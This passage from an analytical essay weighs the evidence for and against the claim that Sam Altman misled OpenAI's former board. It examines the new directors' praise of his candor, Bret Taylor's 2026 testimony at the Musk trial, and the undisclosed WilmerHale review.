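The signatures are good evidence about whether the dismissal could work, but not about whether Altman lied. Taylor would have been right if he had used the figure to argue that the old directors had misjudged their own company. Instead, he used it to answer someone who had just said that Altman lied to her.

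Taylor's own board did not treat the employees' verdict as final. They had demanded that all the directors resign, and D'Angelo was still there.

### "Highly forthcoming"

The new directors' praise for Altman is the only part of the rebuttal that concerns his candor. Taylor and Summers were describing their own experience, and they had no earlier decision to defend because they had not been involved in the quarrel. But they could only describe how Altman treated them, and the charge was about how he had treated other people before they joined the board.

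Someone who is open with one board is more likely to have been open with the last one, but Altman's circumstances make his openness during those six months weak evidence. He had just lost his job, and nearly his company, over an accusation that he kept things from his directors, and a law firm was investigating him for half of that time. Almost any chief executive in that position, even a dishonest one, would have been forthcoming to protect himself.

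Directors can also report only what they know. The old board did not learn who owned the Startup Fund until someone asked D'Angelo about it at dinner. If a journalist had asked the directors a week before the dinner whether Altman was open about his interests, some of them might well have said yes.

Taylor and Summers's praise would have been more convincing if they had described an awkward matter that Altman told them about before they could have heard of it elsewhere. OpenAI's highly restrictive exit agreements were among the awkward matters they could have addressed. As Transformer notes, reports that same month had shown that executives knew about the agreements, but Taylor and Summers did not say in The Economist whether the board had heard about them from Altman or from the newspapers.

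Murati's later testimony is evidence against the new directors' claim that Altman was "consistently collegial" with his managers. She said her difficulties with him continued after he returned, during the same months the claim covers. The new directors may not have known this, especially if she had concluded that complaining to a board was a mistake.

Taylor repeated his assessment under oath on 11 May 2026, as the first witness OpenAI called at the Musk trial. "I think Sam has done a great job as CEO," he said, according to AP's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026), adding that Altman had been "forthright with me and the other board members". This is considerably better evidence than the article in The Economist. Taylor had by then worked with Altman for two and a half years, and it is difficult to keep up a show of good behaviour for that long. His testimony suggests that if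 Altman did mislead the old board, he either changed or found it easier to be honest with the new one.

Taylor was still chair of the company Musk was suing, and had staked his own reputation on keeping Altman. Much of his testimony was not about Altman's candor. Hairsine reports that Taylor also told the court he was surprised by a February 2025 takeover offer from a group led by Musk's company xAI, which he thought contradicted the spirit of Musk's lawsuit.

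The next day, Altman described himself more modestly than Taylor had. Asked whether he always told the truth, he gave the answer most honest people would have to give, which was that he typically did but had told the occasional lie, according to Daily Journal.

### The directors who saw the evidence

Taylor and Summers had a better argument than any of these but barely used it, which is that they kept Altman after hearing both sides and WilmerHale's findings. They wrote that Toner and McCauley had both given the review "ample input", which was "carefully considered as we came to our judgments". D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman, went along with the decision to keep him. The employees signed their letter without seeing the evidence, and the public has seen only fragments of it, so the judgment of people who had access to all of it should carry some weight.

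If the lawyers had found clear proof of repeated, deliberate lies to directors, keeping Altman would have embarrassed two men with long careers and good reputations to protect. Their decision to keep him makes it somewhat less likely that such proof existed.

How much less likely it is that Altman lied, given that he kept his job, depends on what the new directors would have done if they had found that he had. Some people who followed the dispute assumed that lying to a board must always lead to dismissal, and inferred that he had not lied. Zvi starts from nearly the same assumption, that a chief executive who lies in an attempt to control the board has to go. But he is convinced that Altman did so, and concludes that the new board wanted business as usual. Both inferences rest on a guess about whether Taylor and Summers would have kept a chief executive who had lied to his directors. They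 have never said in public whether they would, and they had reason to fear a second upheaval.

If the review had cleared Altman of misquoting McCauley, for instance, Taylor and Summers could have written that it found no evidence he had misrepresented one director's views to another. That sentence would have settled a good deal without exposing any employee or disclosing legal advice. They may have left it out for reasons unrelated to what the review found, but its absence is the biggest gap in the article.

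### "Rather than moving forward"

In both statements, the new directors regretted that Toner was still talking. They named only her, although McCauley had co-written the op-ed. In The Economist, they said she was revisiting issues the review had "thoroughly examined", instead of moving forward.

Taylor, as chair, had understandable reasons to want the subject dropped. OpenAI had a business to run and had just lost several senior safety researchers, and each new interview about November 2023 made it harder to recruit replacements. He owed his loyalty to the organisation as it then was. But an investigation normally ends a public argument by making its findings public. Toner had not previously given any examples, so to outsiders, she appeared to be raising most of these issues for the first time. Zvi disliked the suggestion that she should drop the subject because Altman had won, which he thought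 amounted to saying that "if you get away with it then it didn't count".

Two years later, Musk's lawyers played the former directors' depositions to a jury. OpenAI won that case, but the victory doesn't complete the rebuttal, because Musk lost for suing too late. William Savitt, one of OpenAI's trial lawyers, told The American Lawyer (2026) that he had attacked Musk's case on the ground that only Musk had testified that Altman and Brockman made him false promises about the company's structure. Those alleged promises dated from 2017 and 2018, before either Toner or McCauley had joined the board.
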